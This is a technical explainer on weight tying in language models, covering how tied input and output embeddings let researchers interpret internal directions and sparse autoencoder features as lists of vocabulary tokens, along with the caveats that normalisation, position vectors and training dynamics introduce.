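# Reading language-model features through tied input and output embeddings

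## Embeddings, the residual stream and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into vectors, transforms them layer by layer, and then scores every word or word piece that could come next. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the intermediate vectors represent. One method that takes relatively little compute uses a table already in the model, which gives each vocabulary item its own vector. Many models use the same table to look up items at the input and to score them at the output, a practice called weight tying.

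In such a model, a researcher can take any direction inside the network, compare it with every vector in the embedding table, and list the vocabulary items that score highest. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, made such lists for learned directions in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, without running any text through the model. One list held "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another held "your" and "yours" along with their counterparts in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. These are favorable examples, because both lists come from a sample that had already passed three filters, two of which check how alike the listed items are.

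### One token's path through the model

A token is a word or piece of a word in the model's fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to its Hugging Face model card. A leading space counts as part of the token, so "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. Token lists are full of near-duplicates because the same word can appear in the vocabulary several times.

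The embedding matrix, W_E, has one row per token. Its shape is |V| × d, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and d the length of the model's internal vectors. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version, that makes 50,257 × 768. When token number 15496 comes in, the model copies row 15496, which is 768 numbers long, and this row becomes the starting vector at that position in the text. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position.)

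The layers then add to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + Attn(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Attn is the attention block, which gathers information from earlier positions in the text. FFN is a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with both blocks, so its starting vector receives 24 additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the running vector, called the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. The individual coordinates are not special, because rotating the whole space, along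 with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. If this vector encodes meaning, it is therefore more likely to do so in directions than in single coordinates.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector. In GPT-2 this step is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix, W_U, of shape d × |V|, then produces the scores:

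logits = Norm(x_final) W_U

Each token has one column in W_U, and its logit is the dot product of that column with the normalised vector. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

Despite its name, the unembedding does not invert the embedding. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can only predict the next token from the current one, so it does best when the two matrices together store how likely each token is to follow any other. Given "Barack", the model should give a high score to "Obama", whereas a true inverse would give it to "Barack".

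### Weight tying

A model ties its weights when it uses the same parameters for both matrices, so that W_U is the transpose of W_E:

W_U = W_Eᵀ

With tied embeddings, the same vector represents a token at the input and scores it at the output. In a model without layers, leaving normalisation aside, the logits would come from the product W_E W_Eᵀ. This product is symmetric, so "Barack" after "Obama" would get the same logit as "Obama" after "Barack". A real tied model needs its layers to break this symmetry.

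Two papers from 2016 independently argued for tying. Some older models, including a log-bilinear model by Mnih and Hinton, had already shared the vectors, but their papers did not explain the choice or measure its effect. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, measured the effect in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network then common in language modelling. They reported perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. On the Penn Treebank corpus, tying reduced their large model from 66 to 51 million parameters and lowered its test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3. Training perplexity rose from 37.8 to 48.5, which they took as a sign of less overfitting.

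Tying did not improve every model. On film reviews from IMDB, tying alone made Press and Wolf's small model slightly worse (94.3 to 94.8). In word2vec, a much simpler method for learning word vectors, tying lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings on one benchmark from 0.30 to 0.17. But translation models shrank to less than half their size with no loss of quality when Press and Wolf used one matrix for the encoder's input and the decoder's input and output.

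Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, gave a theoretical reason for tying the input and output embeddings. The usual training target puts all the probability on the one correct word, so a near-synonym counts as just another mistake. They added a second loss with a softer target, which gives some probability to words whose input vectors resemble that of the correct word. Let L be the input matrix (one column per word), W the output matrix, h the network's last hidden vector and u the correct word's input vector. If the target is soft enough and the added loss falls to zero, then W h = Lᵀ u for every training example. Given enough varied examples, the columns of W and Lᵀ must span the same space, so W = LᵀA for some square matrix A. The network can absorb A into its earlier computation, so it loses nothing if W is fixed to Lᵀ from the start.

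This argument depends on the added loss, as their own test shows. They trained a small LSTM on 20,000 words and measured the distance between the two spaces on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (orthogonal). The distance was about 0.06 with the added loss alone and almost 1 with ordinary training. So tying does not emerge under the ordinary loss, and a designer has to impose it.

For small models, the parameters saved are a good enough reason to tie the matrices. In GPT-2 small, the embedding matrix has 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million, parameters. That is close to a third of the model's 124 million, and a separate unembedding would have brought the total to roughly 163 million. The saving matters less as models grow. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate that the embedding matrices make up 73.4% of the parameters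 of Pythia 70M, a small research model, and about 9.2% at 2.8 billion parameters. They also cite Chung and colleagues (2020), who found that separate matrices gave better average results on a multilingual benchmark. Another drawback of tying is that it pulls the shared matrix towards its output role. Separate matrices are now more common in models with several billion parameters or more.

### Which models tie, and how to check

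The table draws on Lopardo and colleagues and, for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, on Liu and Deng.

| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | yes | |
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B | |
| Pythia | | all sizes, 70M to 12B |
| Llama 3.1 | | 8B |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B of February 2024 | OLMo-1B of July 2024; all of OLMo 2 and 3 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and above |

None of these models dates from 2026, and a model's family doesn't reliably show whether the next release will tie its embeddings. The two OLMo-1B runs share a core architecture and came out five months apart, but only one has tied embeddings. For a newer model, it is best to look up whether they are tied.

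On Hugging Face, the `tie_word_embeddings` field in a model's configuration file specifies whether the input and output embeddings are tied. If the file omits the field, the software uses the default for that type of model, which is True for GPT-2 according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.hf.config*, which converts OLMo 2 and 3 models to the Hugging Face format, explicitly sets the field to False.

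Some models combine a language model with other components and nest one configuration inside another. For these, NVIDIA's *tied weights*, a documentation page for one of its software libraries, warns that Hugging Face uses the tying flag at the top level, so a value deeper in the file may have no effect. The names of the stored weights can also mislead. In *Are there two identical embedding tensors, even though embeddings are shared?*, forum user graefics noticed that SmolLM, a family of small tied models, lists both `model.embed_tokens.weight` and `lm_head.weight` after loading, and that the two had the same contents. The surest check is to load the model and compare the numbers in the two tensors. PyTorch stores the output matrix with one row per token, so the comparison needs no transposing.

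### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A researcher who wants to compare internal directions with the vocabulary must first choose the directions. Single neurons, the obvious candidates, are often poor choices because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

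The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of text than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If each property gets its own direction, any two of them interfere a little. This interference is manageable as long as only a few properties are present at once, and most properties of text are rare (few passages are in Korean, and even fewer are HTTP requests). As a result, a single coordinate contributes to many directions and appears to mix unrelated properties when read alone.

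Superposition is probably not the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each followed by a different next token. A neuron that fires for one property leaves a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, while one that fires for two leaves ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. They concluded that redesigning the model would not produce clean neurons, so they looked for clean directions in a trained model.

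A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding them. It is a small separate network that takes a vector x from the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. In the notation of Liu and Deng:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

For an SAE on the residual stream, x has d entries. W_enc has shape d × m and W_dec has shape m × d, where m, the dictionary size, is usually much larger than d. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Feature i has an encoder vector, column i of W_enc, and a decoder vector, row i of W_dec. The SAE takes the dot product of x with the encoder vector, adds a bias and applies σ, which gives the feature's activation z_i. It then adds z_i times the decoder vector to the reconstruction x̂. *Discovering Millions of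 Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the same equations with x as a column vector, which swaps rows and columns. Anyone who extracts a feature's vectors from published weights should therefore check the shapes first.

Training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder vector at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its activations and double its decoder vectors, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. They trained on 8 billion vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

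Neither term in the training objective involves the vocabulary or the next token. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature's effect on the output can therefore serve as a check on the feature, since the autoencoder was not trained to make its decoder vectors favour related tokens.

"Tied" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use "tied weights" for an SAE whose encoder and decoder matrices are transposes of each other, so that the same vector both detects and defines a feature. They expected the two directions to be much the same, and sharing them also halves the memory. Bricken and colleagues kept the matrices separate because they found that the encoder vectors of similar features tilt away from each other, which keeps one feature from firing on the other's inputs.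 In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction. Whether an SAE has tied weights is independent of whether the language model shares W_E and W_U. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, trained their tied SAEs mainly on Pythia models, which have untied embeddings.

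## Why one shared matrix makes internal directions readable

Suppose a layer adds a vector v to the residual stream and no later layer removes it. Write u_t for token t's column in W_U, and leave the final normalisation aside for now. The logit of t was x_final · u_t, and with v added it becomes

(x_final + v) · u_t = x_final · u_t + v · u_t

Adding v to x_final therefore changes the score of t by v · u_t, whatever x_final was. The same arithmetic applies to everything in the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues write the final logits as a sum in which W_U separately multiplies the output of each attention head, the output of each feed-forward block, and the starting vector. Each of these gives one score change per token, as does any direction a researcher has found by other means.

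These are only the direct effects. Later layers also read v and may add output that depends on it. Elhage and colleagues explain that multiplying a neuron's output weights by W_U gives its direct effect on the logits, but that for neurons below the last feed-forward layer, one also has to work out what later layers do with the neuron's output.

On the input side, token t starts as the vector e_t, row t of W_E. A neuron with input weights r receives r · e_t from that vector, so the tokens that excite it most are those with the largest r · e_t. In this sense, a direction v resembles token t if v · e_t is large, because a component that reads along v would respond to t.

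In a tied model, token t's output embedding u_t and input embedding e_t are the same vector, so v · u_t = v · e_t for any internal direction v. The tokens whose embeddings v resembles are therefore also the tokens whose scores v raises.

### A vocabulary of four tokens

Suppose a tied model has two-dimensional vectors and four tokens: "ice" (1, 0.2), "frost" (0.9, 0.1), "the" (2, 3) and "dog" (−0.5, 1). If a layer adds v = (1, −0.5), the score of "ice" changes by 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The other changes are 0.85 for "frost", 0.5 for "the" and −1 for "dog". Sorting the tokens by these changes gives a short list with the two cold words at the top.

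The list describes a change in the scores, not a prediction. If the final vector was (0, 1) before the addition, "the" had a logit of 3 and "ice" had a logit of 0.2. The addition raises these to 3.5 and 1.1, so "the" is still the most likely next token.

The scores of "ice" and "frost" rise together because their vectors are close together. For any two tokens s and t, the score changes differ by v · (e_s − e_t), which can't exceed the length of v times the distance between the two token vectors. For "ice" and "frost" that limit is about 0.16, so no direction as short as v could raise one score much more than the other. GPT-2 small has a similar constraint, since a direction of 768 numbers determines the score changes of all 50,257 tokens. Yang and colleagues (2018) showed that with a single softmax, the table of log-probabilities over all contexts has rank at most d + 1, a general limit that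 *Onóna* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) restates. Part of a token list's coherence therefore comes from the geometry of the vocabulary.

Now take the layers away. "Ice" comes in as (1, 0.2) and goes straight to the output, where it gives these logits:

| | "ice" | "frost" | "the" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors as given | 1.04 | 0.92 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Vectors at length 1 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.707 | −0.263 |

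With the vectors as given, the most likely output for "ice" is "the", with a probability of 69%, even though the vector for "ice" is closest in angle to itself. A dot product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors multiplied by both lengths. The vector for "the" is at 45 degrees to the one for "ice", but it is about 3.6 units long, against 1.02 for "ice", so it still scores higher. Once all vectors are scaled to length 1, only the angle matters and "ice" scores highest. A token is guaranteed to score highest against itself when all vectors have the same length, but not otherwise.

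Real token vectors differ in length, so ranking by dot product and ranking by cosine can produce different lists. The example gives "the" a long vector only for convenience. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, reports that function words in that model tend to have shorter output vectors than the average token.

### One matrix or two

In an untied model, a researcher can still measure resemblance with v W_Eᵀ and the effect on the scores with v W_U, but the results may not match. Suppose the toy model keeps its input vectors but has a separate output matrix in which the vectors for "ice" and "dog" are swapped. Then v = (1, −0.5) still resembles "ice" more than any other token, but it lowers the score of "ice" by 1 and raises the score of "dog" by 0.9.

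In real untied models, a token's input and output vectors show almost no alignment. Lopardo and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia 2.8B. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also finds the two vectors largely orthogonal in untied models, and infers that the layers carry representations from one space into another. The spaces are still related, since the mean cosines rose to 0.574 and 0.518 when Lopardo and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the input matrix to the output matrix. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) calls the two matrices coupled but not identical, and cites Cho and colleagues (2024), who found that the output matrix encoded how probable and how frequent tokens are.

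There is also a mathematical reason not to expect agreement. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains it for word-embedding models, which approximate a table of word statistics by a product of two matrices, W W′ᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W with WA and W′ with W′A⁻ᵀ leaves the product, and therefore the fit, unchanged, but it can change the angles and distances between the word vectors in W. If the model uses the same matrix twice, making the product W Wᵀ, the choices of W that give the same product differ only by rotations and reflections, which preserve angles and distances.

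A transformer without layers is a product of this kind. Tied, its logits determine how similar any two token vectors are. Untied, they leave the similarities among the input vectors open. The output reading survives this freedom, because when A changes the coordinates of v, the inverse change in u_t compensates and v · u_t stays the same. Nothing similar protects v · e_t. (A full transformer has less of this freedom, since its normalisation depends on a vector's length, which A can alter.)

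A researcher can read a direction's effect on the token scores in any model, tied or untied. In a tied model, the same list of scores also shows which input tokens have embeddings that point along the direction.

### The symmetry that layers have to break

The route that leads from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through any layer is the direct path. In a tied model its scores are the product S = W_E W_Eᵀ, which is symmetric because e_a · e_b equals e_b · e_a. For the toy vocabulary, with the current token in the rows and the next token in the columns:

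| | "ice" | "frost" | "the" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ice" | 1.04 | 0.92 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| "frost" | 0.92 | 0.82 | 2.1 | −0.35 |
| "the" | 2.6 | 2.1 | 13 | 2 |
| "dog" | −0.3 | −0.35 | 2 | 1.25 |

"The" after "ice" scores 2.6, and so does "ice" after "the".

Equal logits need not mean equal probabilities, because softmax divides each row by its own sum. "The" follows "ice" with probability 0.69, but "ice" follows "the" with a probability of only about 0.00003, since "the" gives itself a logit of 13. One might hope that this leaves enough room for word order. It doesn't. Let Z_a be the sum of the exponentials in row a, so that P(b | a) = exp(S_ab) / Z_a. Because S_ab = S_ba,

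Z_a P(b | a) = Z_b P(a | b)

In a long text sampled from such a model, token a appears with frequency proportional to Z_a. The pair "a b" is therefore exactly as common as "b a", so the text would contain "York New" as often as "New York".

*Copy Suppression* credits Elhage and colleagues with the general result that a tied transformer without layers cannot perfectly model bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example that " The" often follows a full stop, but a full stop hardly ever follows " The". Nanda calls tying "wildly unprincipled" for this reason, but says it makes no significant difference to performance.

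Layers can supply the missing asymmetry. If they act on a token's vector roughly like a matrix M and add the result to the residual stream, the score of "York" after "New" gains e_New M e_Yorkᵀ, and the score of "New" after "York" gains e_York M e_Newᵀ. M need not be symmetric, so training can make these two terms as different as needed.

The diagonal of S also creates a problem for the layers. Each token's score for itself is its squared length, which is never negative and is often the largest number in its row, but English text seldom repeats a token immediately. *Copy Suppression* considers the need to correct for this as one of three possible reasons for negative heads, which are attention heads that mainly lower the model's confidence in particular tokens. In support of this idea, the models in which the paper found the strongest negative heads, GPT-2 small and Stanford's GPT models,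 all tie their weights. But negative heads also occur in untied models, which this explanation does not cover. The idea also fits the finding that a negative head is least likely to suppress function words, since their vectors are short and their diagonal entries are therefore small. However, the paper notes that its two other explanations predict the same thing.

### Normalisation, position and scale

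The derivation left out the final normalisation. Write r for the root mean square by which RMSNorm divides the vector, and γ for its learned gain, one factor per coordinate. With ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the logit of token t in a tied model is

((x / r) ⊙ γ) · e_t = x · (γ ⊙ e_t) / r

The model therefore scores t at the output with γ ⊙ e_t but still represents it at the input with e_t. In the toy model, a gain of (0.5, 2) changes the score changes for v to 0.3 for "ice", 0.35 for "frost", −2 for "the" and −1.25 for "dog", all divided by r. "Frost" now ranks above "ice", and "the" has moved from third place to last. If every coordinate had the same gain, the order would not change. Apart from the division by r, the direct path is still symmetric with the gain included, because e_a · (γ ⊙ e_b) equals e_b · (γ ⊙ e_a).

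To see which scores v raises, one has to multiply v by the final gain γ before comparing it with the embedding matrix. The final gain is irrelevant on the input side, because the attention and feed-forward blocks that read the stream have their own normalisations, each with a separate gain.

Researchers often fold the gain into the next matrix instead. Elhage and colleagues explain that everything in LayerNorm except the division is a fixed linear map plus an offset, so the weights that follow can absorb it. *Copy Suppression* used this kind of processing in TransformerLens, an interpretability library. The processing changes the weights but not the output probabilities. Folding the gain changes the unembedding from W_Eᵀ to diag(γ) W_Eᵀ, so anyone who loads GPT-2 this way and compares its embedding and unembedding matrices could wrongly conclude that the model is untied.

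Division by r makes v · u_t an approximation, because adding v usually changes r. When v moves the toy vector from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5), r rises from about 0.71 to 0.79. Without any gain, the logit of "the" rises by only 0.18, but it would have risen by 0.71 if r had stayed the same. The approximation is close when v barely changes the vector's length. Since r divides all the logits equally, it can change how much the highest logit exceeds the others, but not which token has it.

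GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which Ferrando and colleagues describe geometrically as a projection that removes whatever lies along (1, 1, …, 1). A direction with the same number in every coordinate therefore has no effect on any logit. It may still produce a token list when compared with the raw embedding matrix. For example, (1, 1) has a dot product of 5 with the toy vector for "the". Subtracting the mean of v before the comparison avoids this false reading. The offset that LayerNorm adds at the end needs no correction, because its effect on each token's logit doesn't depend on the context.

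Position vectors make some internal directions harder to interpret as tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned vector p_i for position i to the embedding e_a of the current token, so the direct path gives token b a score of e_a · e_b + p_i · e_b before normalisation. The second term depends on the current token's position but not on which token it is. A direction that represents position will still have a token list, but the list will contain whichever tokens happen to have embeddings near p_i. Rotary position embeddings, which Nanda describes as the popular method, avoid this problem because they work inside the attention computation and add nothing to the residual stream.

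Gemma models also multiply each row of the embedding matrix by √d at the input but not at the output. This includes Gemma 3, which *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists as tied. In Gemma 2 2B, d is 2,304, so the factor is 48. The input vector of token t is 48 e_t and its output vector, before the gain, is e_t. Both point the same way, so the scaling doesn't change cosines or the order of a token list. It does change magnitudes, so removing a token's starting vector from the stream, for example, means subtracting 48 e_t.

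Luo and colleagues deliberately relax the identity. Their onóna design gives each token two vectors, a_t and b_t. The input is the average of the two, and the output computes one probability distribution from each table and mixes them. A direction then has two output readings, v · a_t and v · b_t, and its input reading is their average. In models of 142 and 330 million parameters, using either table alone for both input and output raised the loss by 0.188 to 0.855 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The full design had a lower validation loss than ordinary tying in 11 of 12 comparisons, though with only one training run per model. If such designs spread, readers will need to know more than whether a model is tied to decide which list to read.

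### The layers in between

Setting W_U = W_Eᵀ constrains the two ends of a model, but the middle layers can use different coordinates. Lopardo and colleagues note that these layers often don't share the final layer's coordinates.

GPT-2 small evidently carries each token's identity in a new form by the end of its first feed-forward block. *Copy Suppression* ran the model on 3,000 documents and subtracted each token's original embedding from the residual stream just after that block. The average loss went from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model predicted no worse without the original embeddings. The paper calls the new form, found in the block's output, the effective embedding. A direction that responds to "ice" in this output may not resemble the row for "ice" in W_E.

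The layers can also exchange information that no token vector expresses well. Elhage and colleagues found that in their wider models, the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions. A direction in the remaining dimensions has a small dot product with every token vector, but sorting the tokens by dot product still puts some at the top.

Even late in the network, token directions can account for only part of what a component reads. *Copy Suppression* examines a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The head attends to an earlier token that the model is about to predict again, and lowers that token's score. If the stream represented this prediction only along the token's output vector, that direction should be enough to predict where the head attends. Recalculating the head's attention from that direction alone recovered 25% of its effect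 on the output distribution. Adding the directions of related words, along with a fitted scale and offset for each token, raised this to 61%. The head also relied on a part of the stream orthogonal to the token's output vector, and *Copy Suppression* could not determine what that part represents.

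## What the shared matrix learns during training

Training adjusts each row of a tied matrix for both input and output. If one purpose dominates, the similarities between rows and the token lists that a researcher reads from them mostly reflect that purpose.

### Two kinds of update

Take a single prediction. Let h be the final vector after normalisation, p_k the probability that the model gives to token k, and y_k a number that is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. Through the output, the gradient of the loss for row k is

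(p_k − y_k) h

Each training step moves the correct token's row slightly towards h, the model's final hidden state. It moves every other row away from h, in proportion to the probability that the model gave that row's token. Every row changes, although most change very little.

The input side also contributes a gradient, but only to the rows of tokens that occur in the text, and this gradient first passes back through all the layers. In a tied model, the input and output gradients for a token add up in the same row.

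Press and Wolf worked out the consequences for their LSTMs, looking at one input word at a time. In the row of the current input word, the output part is proportional to the probability that the word immediately repeats. This is usually close to zero, so the input part dominates. All other rows receive only the output part. The row of a rare word therefore goes through long stretches of training in which only the output side changes it. (The argument is weaker for common tokens in a modern transformer, because a large batch of text contains most of them.)

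In "Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models," Press and Wolf concluded that a tied matrix should resemble an untied output matrix more than an untied input matrix. To test this, they ranked pairs of words by cosine distance in each matrix and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the tied matrix and the untied output matrix was 0.65 in their small LSTM and 0.77 in the large one. The correlation between the tied matrix and the untied input matrix was 0.31 and 0.45 in the same models, respectively.

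### Comparing tied and untied transformers

Lopardo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on transformers. For each tied model they found a close untied relative and measured the cosine between a token's vector in one and its vector in the other. Two separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so a direct comparison says little. They therefore used three versions of the measurement:

- The identity leaves both matrices as they are.
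- The orthogonal version first rotates (or reflects) one matrix to fit the other as well as possible, which preserves all distances and angles within it.
- The linear version fits any linear map by least squares, so it can also stretch and shear the space.

The first pair is the tied and untied OLMo-1B runs. The second is the tied GPT-Neo 2.7B, built as an open replication of GPT-3, and the untied Pythia 2.8B.

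| Matrices compared | Identity | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B: untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo-1B: untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia output and GPT-Neo | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia input and GPT-Neo | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

Two of the three columns clearly favour the output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues also count the identity column as evidence, but its values are too close to zero to show anything.

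Fitting produces some agreement even between unrelated matrices. For two random matrices, the mean cosine is about √(d/|V|) after the best linear map and about 0.85 times that after the best rotation. For OLMo-1B, with 2,048 dimensions (d) and roughly 50,000 tokens (|V|), this gives 0.20 and 0.17. The values in the table are well above these, so the tied matrix has much in common with both untied matrices.

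A second measure, which needs no fitting, counts how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours are the same in two matrices. Lopardo and colleagues found that the tied OLMo-1B matrix shared 73.3% of its neighbours with the untied output matrix and 49.6% with the untied input matrix. Because this measure also works for models with vectors of different lengths, they could compare the tied Qwen3-4B with the untied Qwen3-8B, where the overlap was 71.0% with the output matrix and 36.6% with the input matrix.

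The difference was much smaller for GPT-Neo, 40.8% against 37.2%. Pythia's input and output matrices shared 61.1% of their neighbours with each other, more than either shared with GPT-Neo, so in this pair coming from the same model mattered more than having the same role.

The models in each pair differ in more than tying. The two OLMo-1B runs used different versions of the Dolma dataset, the Qwen3 models differ in size, and GPT-Neo and Pythia have different vocabularies. But in each pair, the untied input and output matrices come from the same model. New data or a larger model could therefore explain the result only by making one of those matrices harder to match than the other. This is possible, but less likely because the same ordering appears in three families.

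### Why the output side dominates

Untied models show how each role behaves on its own. Lopardo and colleagues compared the two matrices of the untied OLMo-1B across its saved checkpoints and found that the output vectors changed faster. After 20,000 steps, the mean cosine between the vectors and their random starting values was about 0.56 for the output matrix and 0.87 for the input matrix. In OLMo-7B, the figures after 50,000 steps were about 0.38 and 0.75. The input matrix partly catches up later. By the end of training, the mean cosine in Pythia 1B had fallen to 0.21 for the output vectors and 0.32 for the input vectors.

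This slow start may also exaggerate the gap between 0.719 and 0.525 in the alignment results, because any random starting values that remain in an input matrix can't match anything in another run. Comparing two untied runs with each other would show how large this effect is.

Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients from the input and output sides separately for the first 1,000 steps. The output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient norm and the input side about 30%. These totals cover the whole matrix, so they do not show how the balance differs between common and rare tokens.

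They then tried to shift the balance. In a second run they multiplied the input gradients by five before adding them to the shared matrix, and stopped both runs after 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens. They compared each result with the untied OLMo-1B at the same step:

| Training of the tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.384 |
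| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both values moved in the predicted direction. Lopardo and colleagues take this as proof that the gradient balance determines which role dominates, but the shifts are tiny and each comes from a single run. If the 70/30 split held throughout, multiplying the input part of the gradient by five would have raised its share to about two-thirds. But the matrix stayed much closer to the output side, and the gap between the two similarities shrank by only an eighth. The relative size of the gradients evidently doesn't fully explain which role dominates. Their consistency may matter too, since many small gradients in the same direction add up, while larger ones in conflicting directions cancel out.

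The experiment was also unlikely to detect a larger shift, because after 10,000 steps the untied input matrix was still close to its random starting point and contained little learned structure for a tied matrix to resemble. In an earlier check at 1,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix was 0.172 with ordinary training and 0.173 with the input gradients multiplied by ten. Both values are about what two random matrices would give after the best rotation.

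Rebalancing did not improve the model. Perplexity on the WikiText-2 corpus rose from 35.71 to 36.64, and results on other benchmarks were mixed.

### Token frequency and vector length

The output gradient also explains why token frequency affects the matrix early in training. At the start, a model gives every token a probability of about 1/|V|. If the final vectors have a nonzero average h̄, a token that makes up a fraction f of the text receives an average push along h̄ of roughly f − 1/|V|. Common tokens therefore move along h̄ and rare ones move against it, until the average predictions match the frequencies. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports findings that fit this account. Output matrices encode average token probability along a common direction, and models learn token frequencies very early in training.

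Token frequency also affects vector length. Lopardo and colleagues plotted length against frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied input matrix, nearly all lengths were still between 0.8 and 1.0, close to where they began. In the untied output matrix and the tied matrix, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their sample of English text and decreased for the most common tokens. The plots for these last two matrices look much alike, which is further evidence that the output side shapes the tied matrix early on.

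Earlier studies cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found a simpler relation, in which frequent tokens had shorter vectors than rare ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of the numbers in its embedding, which is closely related to the vector's squared length. The falling part of the OLMo-1B curve agrees with these results, but the rising part does not, possibly because the plot shows an early stage of training, when the rows of rare tokens have had little time to change.

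Researchers therefore have to measure the relation for each model. It matters whenever they rank tokens by dot product, because tokens in a certain frequency range can take up much of the list.

### A possible cost in the early layers

If the shared matrix mainly serves the output, the first layers may receive less suitable input. Lopardo and colleagues looked for evidence of this with the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction to a layer's vector and then converts it into token probabilities. They compared these probabilities with the model's final prediction using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. At the input layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap between the two models narrowed in later layers.

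The other two pairs had larger gaps at the input, with about 17 bits for GPT-Neo against 7 for Pythia, and about 25 for Qwen3-4B against 12 for Qwen3-8B. In both pairs, the curves began to converge around layer 10.

These figures are questionable. A lens that gave equal probability to all of GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens would diverge from the final prediction by at most 15.6 bits, if the divergence is calculated in the usual direction for a tuned lens. GPT-Neo's trained lens diverged by more. Lopardo and colleagues also used the same number of training steps for the corrections in each pair, so part of the gap may exist because tied models need more steps to fit a good correction, not because their early vectors contain less information.

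Differences between the paired models also matter more here than in the alignment test, because each gap compares two whole models. The Qwen3 result could partly reflect differences in model size, and the OLMo result could partly reflect differences in training data. Lopardo and colleagues warn that later layers may compensate for the higher divergence, in which case it would not hurt the model's performance.

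### Similar contexts and similar meanings

Sharing one matrix would involve no compromise if both roles called for the same geometry. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, set out when this is the case. They define two ways in which tokens u and v can be equivalent:

- They are semantically equivalent if swapping one for the other in any context leaves the model's predictions for a missing token unchanged. This concerns their use as input.
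- They are conditionally equivalent if they are equally probable in every context. This concerns their use as output.

The distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics, is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Under the strict version used here, two tokens are semantically equivalent exactly when they are conditionally equivalent.

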